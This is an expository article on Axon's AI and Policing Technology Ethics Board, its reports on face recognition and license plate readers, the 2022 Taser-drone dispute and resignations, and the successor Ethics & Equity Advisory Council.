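# Axon's AI Ethics Board and its Ethics & Equity Advisory Council

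## Independent advice: Axon's AI Ethics Board from 2018 to 2021

Axon Enterprise is an American company that sells weapons, cameras and software to police. It was formerly called Taser, after the electroshock weapon it still makes. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 94 percent of US policing agencies issue the weapon to officers. Axon is also the country's largest producer of body-worn cameras, and it runs Axon Evidence, a platform where agencies store and manage digital evidence such as camera footage. In 2018 the company counted more than 18,000 law enforcement customers in over 100 countries. Cameras were getting cheaper and the market more competitive, so Axon was turning to software subscriptions for new revenue (NPR, 2018). Some of that software would rely on artificial intelligence.

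From 2018 to 2022 Axon took advice on such products from an outside panel, the AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board (the AI Ethics Board). Axon could reject the board's recommendations. Nine of its twelve members resigned in June 2022 after the company announced Taser-armed drones for schools. That September Axon announced a successor, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, whose members are community leaders and academics. A company might want outsiders like these to give advice that its own staff would not, review products closely before it commits to them, and provide some contact with the people on whom police will use them. The board's record is strongest on advice, and most of that record dates from its first three years.

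### The founding and the open letter

The board met for the first time on April 26, 2018, in Scottsdale, Arizona. Axon (2018) named eight members in a press release that day. Ali Farhadi was a computer scientist who ran the AI company Xnor.ai, and Miles Brundage studied AI at Oxford. Jeremy Gillula was a privacy and civil liberties technologist, and Tracy Ann Kosa was a fellow at Stanford. Barry Friedman, a law professor, directed the Policing Project, a non-profit center at New York University School of Law. The other three were the president of the Police Foundation, the chief of the Houston Metro Police and a Florida sheriff. The board would meet twice a year, and Axon would publish one or two reports annually on its work.

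A coalition of 42 civil rights and civil liberties groups (2018), including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the NAACP and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), wrote to the board the same day. Their main worry was face recognition on body cameras, which Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, had described as "under active consideration," according to IAPP's *Advocates urge Axon to abandon facial recognition consideration*. The groups wanted the board to declare real-time face recognition on body cameras unethical under any safeguards, review all of Axon's digital products, and press for contracts that would let Axon withdraw a product from an agency that misused it. They also objected to the board's makeup, writing that an ethics process that did not center people from the most heavily policed communities "will have no legitimacy."

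The board replied in June 2019 in its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board*. Its members largely conceded the point about representation, saying that they did not claim to represent everyone with a stake in Axon's products and that the board was less diverse than it should be. They added that Axon had invited people from the civil liberties and racial justice community but most had declined, which they regretted. By then the board counted "at least one member from affected communities" among its eleven members.

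The board would not review everything, because its members had neither the time nor the expertise. It received a short briefing on the Taser 7 and the Axon Body 3 camera but did not deliberate on them. The board sided with the coalition on misuse. Axon had argued in early meetings that it could not dictate how customers used its products or watch for abuse, but the board repeatedly told the company that its design choices already controlled some of that use. The board was not completely estranged from the civil rights groups. Jennifer Lynch, who directs surveillance litigation at EFF, later served on it and was among the nine members who resigned.

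### How independent the board was

Axon picked the initial members, consulting some of them as it did so. Sitting members then suggested new ones, and the board ratified them. Three joined in March 2019, according to POLICE Magazine's *Axon Expands AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board with New Members* (2019): Mecole Jordan, who led a federation of community and religious organizations; Christy Lopez, who taught law at Georgetown; and Kathleen O'Toole, a former head of the Seattle and Boston police. Some members worried that the board would perpetuate itself by choosing its own successors, and in 2019 it was still working on a more orderly process.

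Each member received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of the two full meetings, up to $15,000 in total, and Axon paid for travel. Some members turned the honorarium down or gave it to charity. The payments were probably too small to buy anyone's agreement, though they came from the company the board was reviewing.

Confidentiality mattered more. Members signed limited non-disclosure agreements, which had put off some of the civil rights advocates whom Axon invited. The agreements protected trade secrets and covered everything about a product still in development. Members could discuss a technology freely once Axon made it public, but had to keep quiet about ideas Axon dropped before then. The board defended this as necessary to get candid answers from engineers, and reported that Axon had never refused it information. But the arrangement makes the board harder to judge, because outsiders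 wouldn't know if members had talked Axon out of a product before the public heard of it.

Axon's staff, including engineers who thought a product was going wrong, could take complaints to either Mike Wagers or Kosa. Wagers, an Axon employee outside the AI team's chain of command, was the company's liaison to the board. Kosa took complaints on the board's behalf.

The board also needed someone to do its drafting. Axon asked the Policing Project to do this and paid it $20,000 toward its expenses. The other members heard about the decision and did not object. From then on, the Policing Project largely set the agenda, and its director, Friedman, who already had a seat on the board, became chair. With a staff of lawyers, the board could do much more than two meetings a year would have allowed. The lawyers did not work for Axon, although Axon had chosen and partly paid for the staff.

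At its first meeting the board drew up six operating principles, written as commitments from Axon. Under the one on consultation, the board must get "an opportunity to discuss its pros and cons" if a new AI application or police technology might carry substantial ethical risks, and a chance to say how to do it most ethically. In the same principle, Axon promised to bring new products to its advisers "before launching a product that raises ethical concerns," to get their guidance on development. In the other five, which mostly concern information, Axon agreed to explain the logic of its algorithms and how they might be misused, describe the training data and any bias in it, list the inputs each algorithm uses, report on data security, and build tools that allow oversight in the field.

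Under the principles, Axon decides which products raise ethical concerns. The deadline for consulting the board is a product's launch, and the principles don't cover public announcements. Axon did not promise to wait for a vote, follow the advice or explain a refusal, and no principle protects a member from removal.

None of this caused trouble at first. In 2019 the board called Axon "fastidious" about the principles, so much so that company presentations took up much of the meeting time. Members once learned that a product was in development only shortly before they were due to discuss it, which they attributed to the rush to brief a new body. Axon then began sending short videos in advance and scheduling meetings around product development.

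### Face recognition

The board wrote a four-step framework for judging products. Members first describe a use case, a specific thing police might do with the technology, without settling the design. They then look for benefits, considering what problem the product should solve, how serious it is, and how certain they can be that the product will help. Third, they consider the potential harms: misuse, more stops and arrests, loss of privacy, racial disparities, secrecy, and violations of constitutional rights. In the last step, they consider design features that might increase the benefits and reduce the harms. Some use cases failed at the second step because nobody could name a meaningful benefit. The board made clear that the framework could not be applied mechanically, since reasonable people weigh benefits and harms differently.

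Face recognition was the board's first major test. The board adopted Axon's distinction between three technologies. Face detection finds that there is a face in an image. Face re-identification follows the same face through a video. Face matching compares a face with those in a database to identify the person, which is what most people mean by face recognition. Axon was developing detection and re-identification to blur faces in footage before its release. The board supported this because the cost of redaction keeps a lot of footage from the public, but matching was disputed.

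Members worked through three uses they expected to be among the less controversial: identifying a driver who has forgotten her license, spotting people on a short "most wanted" list, and finding missing people whose families have enrolled them. Each was harder than it looked. Nobody knew how often police take a driver to the station just to identify her. Asking for the driver's consent would help less than it seems, because people do not feel free to refuse a police officer. A "most wanted" list could grow to include everyone with an open warrant, and most open warrants are for minor offenses. The board also wondered whether police should hold the registry of missing people at all.

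The board did not rule for or against any of the three. It reached six general conclusions:

1. Face recognition is not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It should stay off them at least until it performs far better, and equally well across races, ethnicities, genders and other groups.
2. People assessing an algorithm should look at its false positive and false negative rates, and stop talking about "accuracy."
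3. The board would not endorse any face recognition product that customers can completely customize, because police could turn it to uses that nobody had reviewed.
4. No jurisdiction should adopt the technology without an open, democratic process in which the public can object.
5. Development should start from evidence of a real benefit. Without that, there is no need to discuss costs.
6. Any weighing of costs and benefits has to reckon with how policing actually works and with the limits of the equipment.

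A false positive is a match to the wrong person, and a false negative is a failure to recognize someone who is in the database. Engineers can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other, and the right balance depends on the use. A few mistaken alerts may be acceptable in a search for a missing person with dementia, but a mistaken alert from a "most wanted" list can send an officer who expects violence toward an innocent person.

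A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how rare the wanted people are. In an invented example, cameras scan 100,000 people, 10 of whom are on the list. If the system wrongly flags 0.1 percent of those who are not on the list and catches 90 percent of those who are, it will produce about 100 false alerts and 9 correct ones, so roughly eleven alerts in twelve will point to the wrong person. Yet the system has classified 99.9 percent of the people correctly, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure. If engineers make the system stricter, so that it wrongly flags only 0.01 percent but catches 60 percent, it will produce about 10 false alerts and 6 correct ones, and miss four wanted people. If the false positive rate is higher for Black people than for white people, mistaken stops will also fall more heavily on Black people.

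Axon announced its decision on June 27, 2019, the day the report came out. In a statement quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*, Smith said that the company "will not be commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time." The Policing Project presented this as full acceptance, writing in *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off its products* that Axon had agreed to the board's call not to proceed with developing face matching.

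The board had asked Axon not to develop any face matching products, for body cameras or for Axon Evidence. Smith's sentence covered only selling them, and only on body cameras. Xconomy's *As Cities Ban Face Recognition, Body-Cam Firm Axon Also Nixes It* reported that Axon also said it would keep researching the problems the board had identified, including ways to remove bias from algorithms. The words "at this time" were reasonable, since the board itself planned to look again if the technology improved, but they also left room for the face recognition test that Axon ran with police in Edmonton, Canada, in 2025.

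It is unclear how much the board changed here. Axon had told its members that nobody at the company was working on face matching for a product, and camera batteries could not have powered continuous scanning through a shift, so Axon was giving up something it could not yet sell. But Smith had been openly interested a year earlier, and NPR had pointed out that real-time face recognition could help Axon sell its software subscriptions. A public refusal by the largest maker of body cameras, with published reasons, was worth having even if Axon gave up little by making it.

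### License plate readers

The next product, an automated license plate reader, was much closer to market. Such a device photographs passing cars, reads their plates, and usually stores each plate number with the time and place. Most systems also check the plate against a "hot list" of vehicles that police are looking for and alert the officer to a match. Early mobile versions cost nearly $25,000 per car, so few agencies could equip more than a handful. Axon planned to build the reader into its dashboard cameras, which would let an agency put one in every patrol car.

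Axon raised the idea with the board in May or June 2019. A subcommittee met several times over the summer, and the full board met in September. On October 23, Axon announced the product and the board released its *Second Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon had consulted the board roughly as the operating principles described, while the company could still change the design.

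The board found the benefits plausible but the evidence for them thin. License plate readers do help officers find stolen cars, but the report cites ACLU figures from Maryland, where a state center collected more than 29 million plate reads in the first half of 2012. Only 0.2 percent produced a hit, and 97 percent of the hits were for a suspended or revoked registration or an emissions violation. That leaves about 1,700 hits for everything else, including stolen cars and violent crime.

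The harms were easier to document, though not to measure. Officers had held innocent people at gunpoint after mistaken alerts. One company said it had a database of 9 billion scans from private sources, presumably nearly all of drivers not suspected of anything. In Oakland, California, EFF had found more scanning in areas with more Black and Latino residents. One vendor reportedly gave police free plate readers if they agreed to flag drivers who owed court fines, then took a 25 percent fee when a driver paid at the roadside.

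The board made 15 recommendations to Axon, other vendors and police. It said agencies should acquire plate readers only after a public process and under a published policy. Hot lists should generally leave out civil infractions, minor offenses and warrants for unpaid fines, and Axon should set its defaults accordingly. The board also said vendors should let agencies switch off immigration alerts, and officers should check a plate by eye before stopping a car. It recommended that Axon make the shortest workable retention period the default, but felt unable to specify a number of days. Vendors should also build in audit trails, claim no right to access or share police data, and receive no money from fines.

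This advice is in tension with the earlier report, in which the board refused to endorse a face recognition tool that customers could completely customize. For plate readers, the board asked for an adjustable tool and relied on defaults to steer customers. The difference seems to be timing. Police use of face recognition was still mostly hypothetical, whereas plate readers were already widespread and getting cheaper with or without Axon. The board therefore advised on the terms for offering them. It explicitly did not endorse plate readers in general or Axon's decision to sell them, and it called for government regulation because a single careful vendor could not set the rules for a whole market.

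Critics of the technology welcomed the report. EFF called it "damning" and noted that a major police vendor's oversight body was now saying what advocates had said for years. Axon replied that its approach was consistent with the recommendations and that it had never sold public safety data, according to Security Today's *Axon Brings License Plate Recognition Technology, and Self-Regulation, To Police Dash Cameras* (2019).

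The product became Fleet 3, which Axon announced in 2020. The board updated its recommendations, and after a series of meetings Axon agreed to "nearly all" of them, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. The board also had the Policing Project begin an audit of Flock Safety, Axon's partner on the technology. The technology then came into wide use, as the board had predicted. In Austin, Texas, nearly 500 police vehicles had Axon plate readers by April 2025, according to the Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader*. The city's own rules allow officers to detain or arrest people based on plate data only for felonies, the more serious misdemeanors, and certain hate or sex crimes. These limits are close to what the board had wanted for hot lists.

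### Other advice, taken and refused

The clearest case of Axon pulling back came in 2020, over a feature it had already built called Social Media and Webpage Evidence. The feature let the public capture posts and web pages and send them directly to police through Axon Citizen, the company's platform for tips and evidence. The 2018 coalition had warned that Axon Citizen could amplify racial bias. Board members worried about privacy, faked videos, over-policing, and protection for people who submitted evidence of police misconduct. Axon gave way, though the Policing Project's accounts differ on how far. It wrote in its summary of the year that Axon disconnected the feature from Axon Citizen, but wrote on its page for the *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report* that Axon discontinued the feature.

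The board also prompted smaller changes inside Axon. At its suggestion, Axon trained its AI developers on implicit bias in 2019, and the company later incorporated the board's framework into product development. The board had long argued that Axon's real customer was the community, not the police department. In response, Axon hired Regina Holloway from the Policing Project as vice president of community impact and formed a coalition of community leaders. When members resigned in 2022, their *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* still cited the face recognition decision, the social media tool and Axon's support for legislation on plate readers as examples of real influence.

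Axon's refusals of the board's advice are harder to trace. The same members wrote that they had "seen Axon reject our advice on some prior occasions" (quoted in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023), but they did not say there which occasions they meant. Accepting "nearly all" of the Fleet 3 recommendations implies that Axon turned down at least one, which the Policing Project did not identify in its summary. The best-documented case is persistent surveillance, the use of cameras to watch a place continuously. Friedman and colleagues wrote that the board had long cautioned Axon against it, and Axon's 2022 plan for drones in schools depended on it.

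## The promise to consult: the Taser-drone vote and the resignations of 2022

The school drones grew out of an older proposal for police. In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to develop Project ION, a Taser module that officers could attach to a drone or robot and fire from a distance. *Axon halts Taser drone work* (Dastin and Dave, 2022) reported that Axon had explored the idea since at least 2016. Smith had described such a drone stopping a shooter in his 2019 book, *The End of Killing*. In October 2021, while the board was still reviewing ION, he discussed Taser drones publicly in Defense One's *The Inventor of the Taser and the Body Cam* (2021), saying they might be three years away once Axon had written its "laws of robotics." The first law would put an identified human in control of the decision to fire.

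### Designing a pilot before voting on it

The board spent more than a year on ION. A subcommittee did research, talked to Axon's staff, and drafted recommendations for the full board, and Axon agreed that the board would publish a report on its decision. Several members thought that armed drones at protests or on the border did not deserve further discussion. The board limited its review to the use it found most persuasive, in which an officer faces an armed person, cannot safely get close, and would otherwise fire a gun.

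This use depends on the Taser's short range. The Taser 7 reaches up to 25 feet, and officers usually need to be closer to hit their target reliably. By a policing rule of thumb, a person can sprint 21 feet in 1.5 seconds, so an officer at the edge of Taser range has less than two seconds if someone charges with a knife. A gun works from much farther away. If a drone could carry the Taser forward while the officer stayed back, the officer might not need the gun.

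Board members first designed the best trial program they could, then voted on whether Axon should run it, assuming Axon would implement every part. Friedman and colleagues explain in their January 2023 report that members did not want to argue about armed drones in the abstract. Under this approach, a member who voted no could not be objecting to a missing safeguard. The board also knew that Axon might go ahead whatever the vote, and wanted firm conditions ready if it did.

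Axon supplied some general principles: operators should use only non-deadly force, humans should answer for each decision to use it, and someone should review every incident. The board added much more, including these conditions:

- ION could never carry a firearm or fire on its own. A human had to decide on each shot, so an operator could not tell the drone to fire at everyone holding a gun.
- The weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing it complied with the law and the department's policy.
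- A police department would need authorization from its legislature, plus an internal policy banning every use that it did not expressly allow. One member thought the internal policy was enough.
- A public website would give details of each incident, with video. If local law prohibited this, Axon would not sell ION there.
- Axon would vet its customers and disable the device if a department misused it. One way to do this would be to sell ION as a service.

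Officers would also have to be on the scene, try to calm the situation first unless the person posed an imminent threat, and keep the person in view unless that was unsafe. Independent auditors would check any AI that helped aim the weapon. The power to disable a misused device resembles what the civil rights coalition had wanted from Axon's contracts in 2018.

### Whether Tasers replace guns

The argument for ION depended on officers using a Taser instead of a gun when they could. Some members wanted to know whether this had happened with ordinary Tasers, or whether officers who had them used force more often. Axon agreed to pay for a review of the research, which Jennifer Doleac and Maya Mikdash wrote. The version that Friedman and colleagues cite dates from December 2022, seven months after the vote. Only three of the existing studies supported any conclusions about cause and effect.

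In Chicago, Bocar Ba and Jeffrey Grogger found that police use of force rose by 10 percent overall after officers got Tasers. Officers used them where they would previously have used milder force or none, and firearm use did not fall to offset the increase. Use of force did decline after Axon changed its training materials in 2012. William Sousa and colleagues got a more encouraging result from a training exercise in Las Vegas, where officers with Tasers used them in place of intermediate and more serious force. But those officers knew that nobody was going to hurt them.

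In the third study, from the United Kingdom, Barak Ariel and colleagues found that officers used force 23 percent more often on shifts that included Taser-equipped officers than on shifts that did not. The researchers had not randomized which officers carried the weapon, so the difference could be because more aggressive officers may have signed up for Taser training first.

None of these studies involved drones. The Chicago result looks worst for ION, because Tasers there added to the use of force without replacing guns. But those were handheld Tasers, with the short range that ION was meant to overcome, so the study doesn't rule out that a remote Taser would do better. The findings give firmer grounds for worrying that police would use more force overall, especially if officers could do so without risk to themselves.

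They also suggest that the answer may differ by country. Most British officers do not carry guns, so a Taser would replace little lethal force there. Police killed three people in England and Wales and 11 in Germany in the most recent year with data, while American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year. Some members therefore wanted to decide on the United States separately.

### Eight votes to four

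In May 2022, the board voted eight to four to advise Axon against running the pilot. Friedman said in The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* that the meeting was easily the board's most fraught, partly because everyone understood why police might want the weapon.

The four started from the number of people police kill, which nobody seemed able to reduce. The board's police members described cases from their own departments in which such a weapon might have saved a life. The four thought the safeguards reduced the harms enough to justify a trial in a few cities, and some of them cared a great deal that elected representatives would have to approve it first. A trial could also have produced better evidence than the three Taser studies, since the board's design required Axon to share outcome data with researchers. At least five of the nine people who later wrote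 up this debate had voted no, so the minority might have put its own case more strongly.

The eight accepted that ION might save lives and that Axon was willing to build the safeguards, but they doubted that the safeguards would work in American police departments as they are. Many of the conditions were department policies, which restrain officers only if someone enforces them. Departments already have Taser policies, yet officers have used Tasers on young children and on people in handcuffs. Lawsuits do little to deter this. Under qualified immunity, people cannot win damages from officers who have not violated clearly established law, and officers who lose almost never pay the damages themselves.

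The eight also considered what would happen if the pilot succeeded. The board had designed it for an ideal department, but Axon could then sell ION to many of the country's roughly 18,000 agencies, which vary enormously in quality. Axon could vet a department but not every officer the department hired. In Florida, according to a study the former members cite, agencies employed just under 1,100 previously fired officers in an average year.

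The operator's distance was a further problem. Some scholars of military drones warn that operators who see people as figures on a screen may feel less responsible for hurting them. The amount of force the law allows police to use also depends partly on the danger an officer faces. An operator at a safe distance faces none, so rules written for officers on the street might allow too much force. Some members thought money for new weapons would be better spent on alternatives to police, for example for people in a mental health crisis.

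Much of the disagreement was about whether the pilot would stay limited. The four were judging a trial in a few cities that had agreed to it, while the eight gave more weight to what would follow if it worked. The eight were probably right that a successful trial would be hard to contain, since Axon was unlikely to run one unless it hoped to sell the product. But their argument is awkward because it would apply to almost any new police weapon until policing itself improved, so Axon could not have answered it with better engineering. Even the supervisor's lock, which an officer could not simply ignore, relied on the judgment of another person in the same department.

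Members also considered how Axon's entry would affect the rest of the market. As the dominant company, Axon might set a high standard that the public and lawmakers would expect of everyone. Or it might make armed police drones seem normal and prompt competitors to sell them without the safeguards, which would pressure Axon to drop its own. The board had faced a similar choice over license plate readers in 2019, but those were already spreading, while armed police robots were not. The Dallas police had, however, killed a gunman in 2016 with explosives on a bomb-disposal robot. The risk of setting off a race among competitors was therefore more serious with ION, though there was little evidence for either prediction.

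### The announcement

The board planned to publish its reasons that fall and had not yet explained them to Smith. On May 24, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, soon after a mass shooting at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. On May 31, an Axon employee emailed Friedman that the company was going ahead with Taser drones and would present them as an answer to school shootings. Friedman called an emergency video meeting late that night. The board had about 48 hours to respond, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022), and Friedman repeatedly urged Axon to hold off.

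Axon announced its Taser drone in a press release on the morning of Thursday, June 2. Axon (2022) said it had "formally begun development" and would have a proof of concept in 2023 and a full system in 2024. Far down the page, it disclosed that most of the board had advised against police use of such drones, and said it had asked the board to reconsider in light of the shootings. Hours later, Axon tweeted a statement in which the board unanimously called the decision "deeply regrettable." The company's shares rose nearly 6 percent on the announcement.

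The school plan was very different from the pilot that the board had rejected:

| | Pilot the board reviewed | School plan |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Replace an officer's gun when getting close is dangerous | Stop a mass shooter in under 60 seconds |
| Location | A small number of cities | Schools and other public places, with drones already installed |
| Operator | An officer on the scene, with a supervisor's approval to fire | A trained operator working remotely |
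| Cameras | Video from the drone | Live feeds from networks of security cameras, with human and AI monitoring |

Axon kept some of the earlier principles, ruling out lethal weapons and promising that a human would make every decision to fire. But board members had discussed school shootings only briefly and had never designed safeguards for them. The cameras worried members most, because schools with such systems often use them to punish students for minor infractions. Black students are also four times more likely to attend heavily monitored schools, according to research that Friedman and colleagues cite.

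Members also thought the plan would not work, because mass shooters often wear body armor, which can stop a Taser, and a drone cannot fly through a closed door. Smith answered similar questions on Reddit that Friday, suggesting that drones could wait in hallways and enter rooms through special vents, at a cost of about $1,000 a year per school. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) reported that Smith also said the operator could ram the drone into the shooter if the Taser failed.

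### Smith's defense

Smith set out his reasoning most fully in *How non-lethal armed drones can help address school shootings* (Smith, 2022), an essay published with the announcement. He argued that the national debate always stalls between gun laws that politicians cannot pass and a proposal to arm teachers, which he considered reckless because even trained police struggle to use their weapons under pressure. He compared drones to fire sprinklers, which a building has in place before anyone needs them. He acknowledged that the idea sounded "faintly ludicrous" to some people, and wrote that no such drone should enter a school without rigorous debate and laws to govern it.

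Smith wanted to have that debate immediately. In interviews reported in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, he said he was "catastrophically disappointed" that police in Uvalde had waited more than an hour to confront the gunman. He thought that if Axon waited another six months, people would forget the pain and focus on what might go wrong with drones. He denied on Reddit that Axon was trying to profit from the tragedy, saying there were much easier ways to make money.

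Smith also denied ignoring the board. He said he had heard its concerns and disagreed, and that Axon would keep consulting it about a product that was still years away and might never prove feasible. Axon had itself published the board's dissent. Smith defended the board's advisory role by saying that Axon had filled it with people skeptical of the police because it wanted to hear from them, and that if the board could make decisions, Axon would have to appoint more members who favored the police side. This is a reasonable argument for an advisory board, but it does not explain why Axon could not wait for the board's advice.

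Axon later responded to a shareholder proposal to end the drone work by estimating that a better handheld Taser could reduce fatal police shootings by about 40 percent, and that a better Taser and drones together might avert up to 72 percent. Axon did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it. The estimates cover only police shootings, so they support the pilot that the board rejected, not drones in schools.

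The weakest part of Smith's defense is the timing. Friedman agreed that school shootings were a crisis but pointed out that Axon would have nothing ready for a couple of years, even on its own best timeline. Smith may have been right that public attention would fade, but he could have called for a debate in June without announcing a development program and delivery dates. He half conceded this within days, in a statement quoted in Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). He acknowledged that passion had "led us to move quickly" and said that the date was not an actual launch timeline.

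### The pause and the resignations

That statement announced that Axon was pausing the project. News reports differ on whether the pause came before or after the resignations. Fronteras Desk put both on Monday, June 6, with the resignations first. But Axon's statement dates from Sunday, June 5, and Dastin and Dave reported that Wael Abd-Almageed, an engineering professor on the board, had told Reuters earlier that he and eight colleagues were resigning. DroneDJ (2022) also dates Abd-Almageed's remark to that Sunday. Smith knew that members were leaving when he paused the work, since his statement expressed regret that some had "chosen to withdraw." The nine published their joint statement the next day. The pause was probably in part a response to their resignations, though Smith attributed it to "feedback" in general.

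In their statement, which the Policing Project published, the nine complained that Axon had rejected their advice on Taser drones and bypassed its commitment to consult them. They had always accepted that Axon could reject their advice, and it had done so before. Friedman made the same distinction to the Associated Press, saying that Axon sometimes took the board's advice and sometimes did not, but that either decision should follow "thoughtful discussion and coordination."

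The resignation of Mecole Jordan-McBride, who had joined the board in 2019 as Mecole Jordan, shows that the distinction was real. She was one of the four who voted for the police pilot, so she cannot have resigned in protest at Axon overruling her vote. She told The Record that the school plan seemed fanciful and like an emotional response that Axon had not thought through. By then she worked at the Policing Project, which Friedman directed, so her decision may not have been entirely separate from his. The nine also objected to the plan itself, above all to the surveillance, and some might have resigned over that even if Axon had consulted them properly.

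Whether Axon broke its promise depends partly on the wording. Under the operating principles, Axon had until a product's launch to consult the board, and Smith could fairly say that he had launched nothing. But Axon had also promised the board a chance to discuss the pros and cons of risky technologies and guide their development. The board had not yet evaluated armed drones in schools when Axon announced that development had begun. Two days' notice of a decision that Smith had apparently already made is not consultation in any useful sense. Smith complained that members left before Axon could address their technical questions, but the board had been preparing a report on its concerns when he went ahead without it.

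Three of the twelve members stayed. (Police Magazine and some others counted 13 members, but the vote and the former members' own report both give twelve.) Protocol reported that the board included two former police chiefs, who Smith said had supported the drone proposal. None of the nine who resigned was a former chief, so both chiefs presumably stayed. The three do not seem to have explained their decision publicly. They may have stayed partly because they supported the police pilot, but they had also joined the unanimous statement against the announcement.

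They did not stay long, because the board disbanded soon afterward. In January 2023, the nine worked with the Policing Project to publish the reasons for the May vote. Their non-disclosure agreements still applied, so they wrote only about what Axon had already made public.

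## Community advice: the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council since 2022

Axon had a second group of outside advisers when the AI Ethics Board collapsed. The company had created a Community Impact team in July 2020, which Regina Holloway came to lead. In 2021, at the board's urging, Axon formed the Community Advisory Coalition, a group of community leaders who would comment on its products. In April 2022 Axon (2022) named eleven coalition members. It described the board as "independent" but said the coalition was "housed under" the Community Impact team and worked under Holloway's direction.

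On September 1, 2022, Axon announced the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council (EEAC), which it presented as a combination of its AI ethics board and the coalition. In practice the council was mostly the coalition renamed, since ten of its first eleven members had sat on the coalition and none of the nine people who resigned from the board joined. The eleventh member was Giles Herdale, a British specialist in digital policing who had co-chaired an independent ethics panel for UK police. He may have been one of the three board members who stayed, which would make him the only person to move from the board to the council, but Axon's biographies of him do not mention the board.

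### Who sits on the council

Several of the first members had firsthand experience of prison or violence. Devon Simmons and Jeff Taylor had been in prison and later worked on criminal justice reform. While in prison, Taylor drafted a bill that led to the early release of thousands of prisoners. Bertha Purnell, a retired nurse, became a community advocate after losing her youngest son to gun violence in 2017. Michelle Vilchez had run a conflict resolution center, Tonya Strozier was a school principal, Kelvin Sauls was a minister and community organizer, and Louis Frye mentored young people in poor neighborhoods.

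The other three were academics. Desmond Patton, who became the council's facilitator, studies gangs, young people and social media. Broderick Turner, a marketing professor, studies how body-camera video changes people's judgments of the police. Wilneida Negrón is a political scientist who has worked on race and technology at the Ford Foundation.

The council's membership was much closer to what civil rights groups had called for in 2018. But those groups had also wanted the advisers to review all of Axon's digital products, and Axon gave the council a much narrower role.

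In October 2022, Axon added a seven-member UK council, also under Holloway, to advise its British research office (Axon, 2022). Herdale sat on this council too. Four of the seven members had ties to Bristol or its police force, so the council was not very representative of the country.

The US council had eight members by November 2024, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. Sauls, Frye and Strozier had left, and Sean Walton, a civil rights lawyer from Ohio, had joined. Purnell had died by April 2025.

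### How the council differs from the board

| | AI Ethics Board | Ethics & Equity Advisory Council |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Barry Friedman, an outside law professor, with staff from the Policing Project | Regina Holloway, an Axon vice president, with Patton as facilitator |
| Members | Mainly specialists in law, technology and policing | Mainly community leaders and academics |
| Scope | Technologies that might carry serious ethical risks | A limited number of early-stage products each year |
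| Meetings | Two full meetings a year, plus subcommittees | An annual kickoff, plus work with product teams since 2024 |
| Publications | Reports in the board's own name | Annual reports from Axon |
| Rules | Six published operating principles | None on Axon's website in 2023 |
| Right to be consulted | A promise of consultation before Axon launched a risky product | No public promise, as of 2023 |

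The council has one possible advantage. In 2024 Axon began assigning members to product teams early in development, according to their expertise. An adviser who raises a problem at that stage may get it fixed easily, before anyone has promised the product to customers. But advisers who work alongside a team for months may find it harder to tell the company to abandon the product.

In 2023 The Markup looked for public evidence of the council's work and found very little. Axon's website had no reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles, and the company declined to make members available for interviews. Axon also appeared to have removed the old board's reports from its site, though the Policing Project still hosts them. Axon maintained that the council was independent, though Holloway's role casts some doubt on that.

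Axon later answered part of this criticism with a year-end report on the council's work in 2023. The following year it expanded this into a Responsible Innovation Report, which it describes as a review of the year for both the council and the Community Impact team. Axon's annual reviews of its own advisory program are much less useful to a city deciding whether to buy a product than the board's reports on single technologies.

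The Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes nonviolent alternatives to conflict, raised a different complaint in its shareholder proposal to end Axon's work on armed drones. The foundation wrote that Axon had not sought meaningful input from the coalition or Holloway, let alone the board, before announcing the school drones. If so, the people who went on to form and run the council had already seen Axon ignore them on its most controversial product. The foundation also objected that Smith would not commit to following the new council's advice. Axon had never promised to follow the board's advice either, but it had at least promised to ask for it.

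Axon defended the drones in the same reply that contained its 72 percent estimate. It estimated that with drones alone, police could probably have avoided lethal force in 57 percent of fatal police shootings.

### Training, a framework and Draft One

Much of the council's known work is training. Patton led the first two online sessions of the course "Ethical Tech," in which more than 350 employees learned how their backgrounds might bias the products they design, according to Axon. In 2024, council members and outside experts taught further sessions for research and development staff. The council also reviews products using what Holloway, in *Co-Creating Public Safety with Community*, calls a Racial Equity Toolkit.

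Its most visible project is the Responsible Innovation Framework, which Axon published in 2024 and says it developed "in close partnership" with the council. The framework, set out in Axon's *Innovating Responsibly*, covers weapons, cameras, real-time video, AI and robotics. Axon commits to testing AI products for bias before release, keeping humans in charge of critical decisions, and never letting a robot decide to use force. The last commitment is a clear limit, but many of the others, such as "striking a balance" between better information for police and civil liberties, are so general that it would be hard to show Axon had broken them.

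The framework has been useful to Axon in its dealings with regulators and the public. In May 2025, the company cited the council's feedback as evidence that it already followed the values of the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for applying parts of the European Union's AI law early (Axon, 2025).

Axon credits the council with more influence on Draft One than on any other product. The software uses generative AI to draft police reports from body-camera audio. Axon (2025) said it had received "extensive input" from the council and from police, who helped shape the product's design and policy. The company chose the name to remind officers that the text was only a starting point. By default, it limited the tool's use in high-risk incidents such as felonies and arrests. It also ran a study of racial bias and a double-blind study of report quality. Axon did not specify which of these steps came from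 the council.

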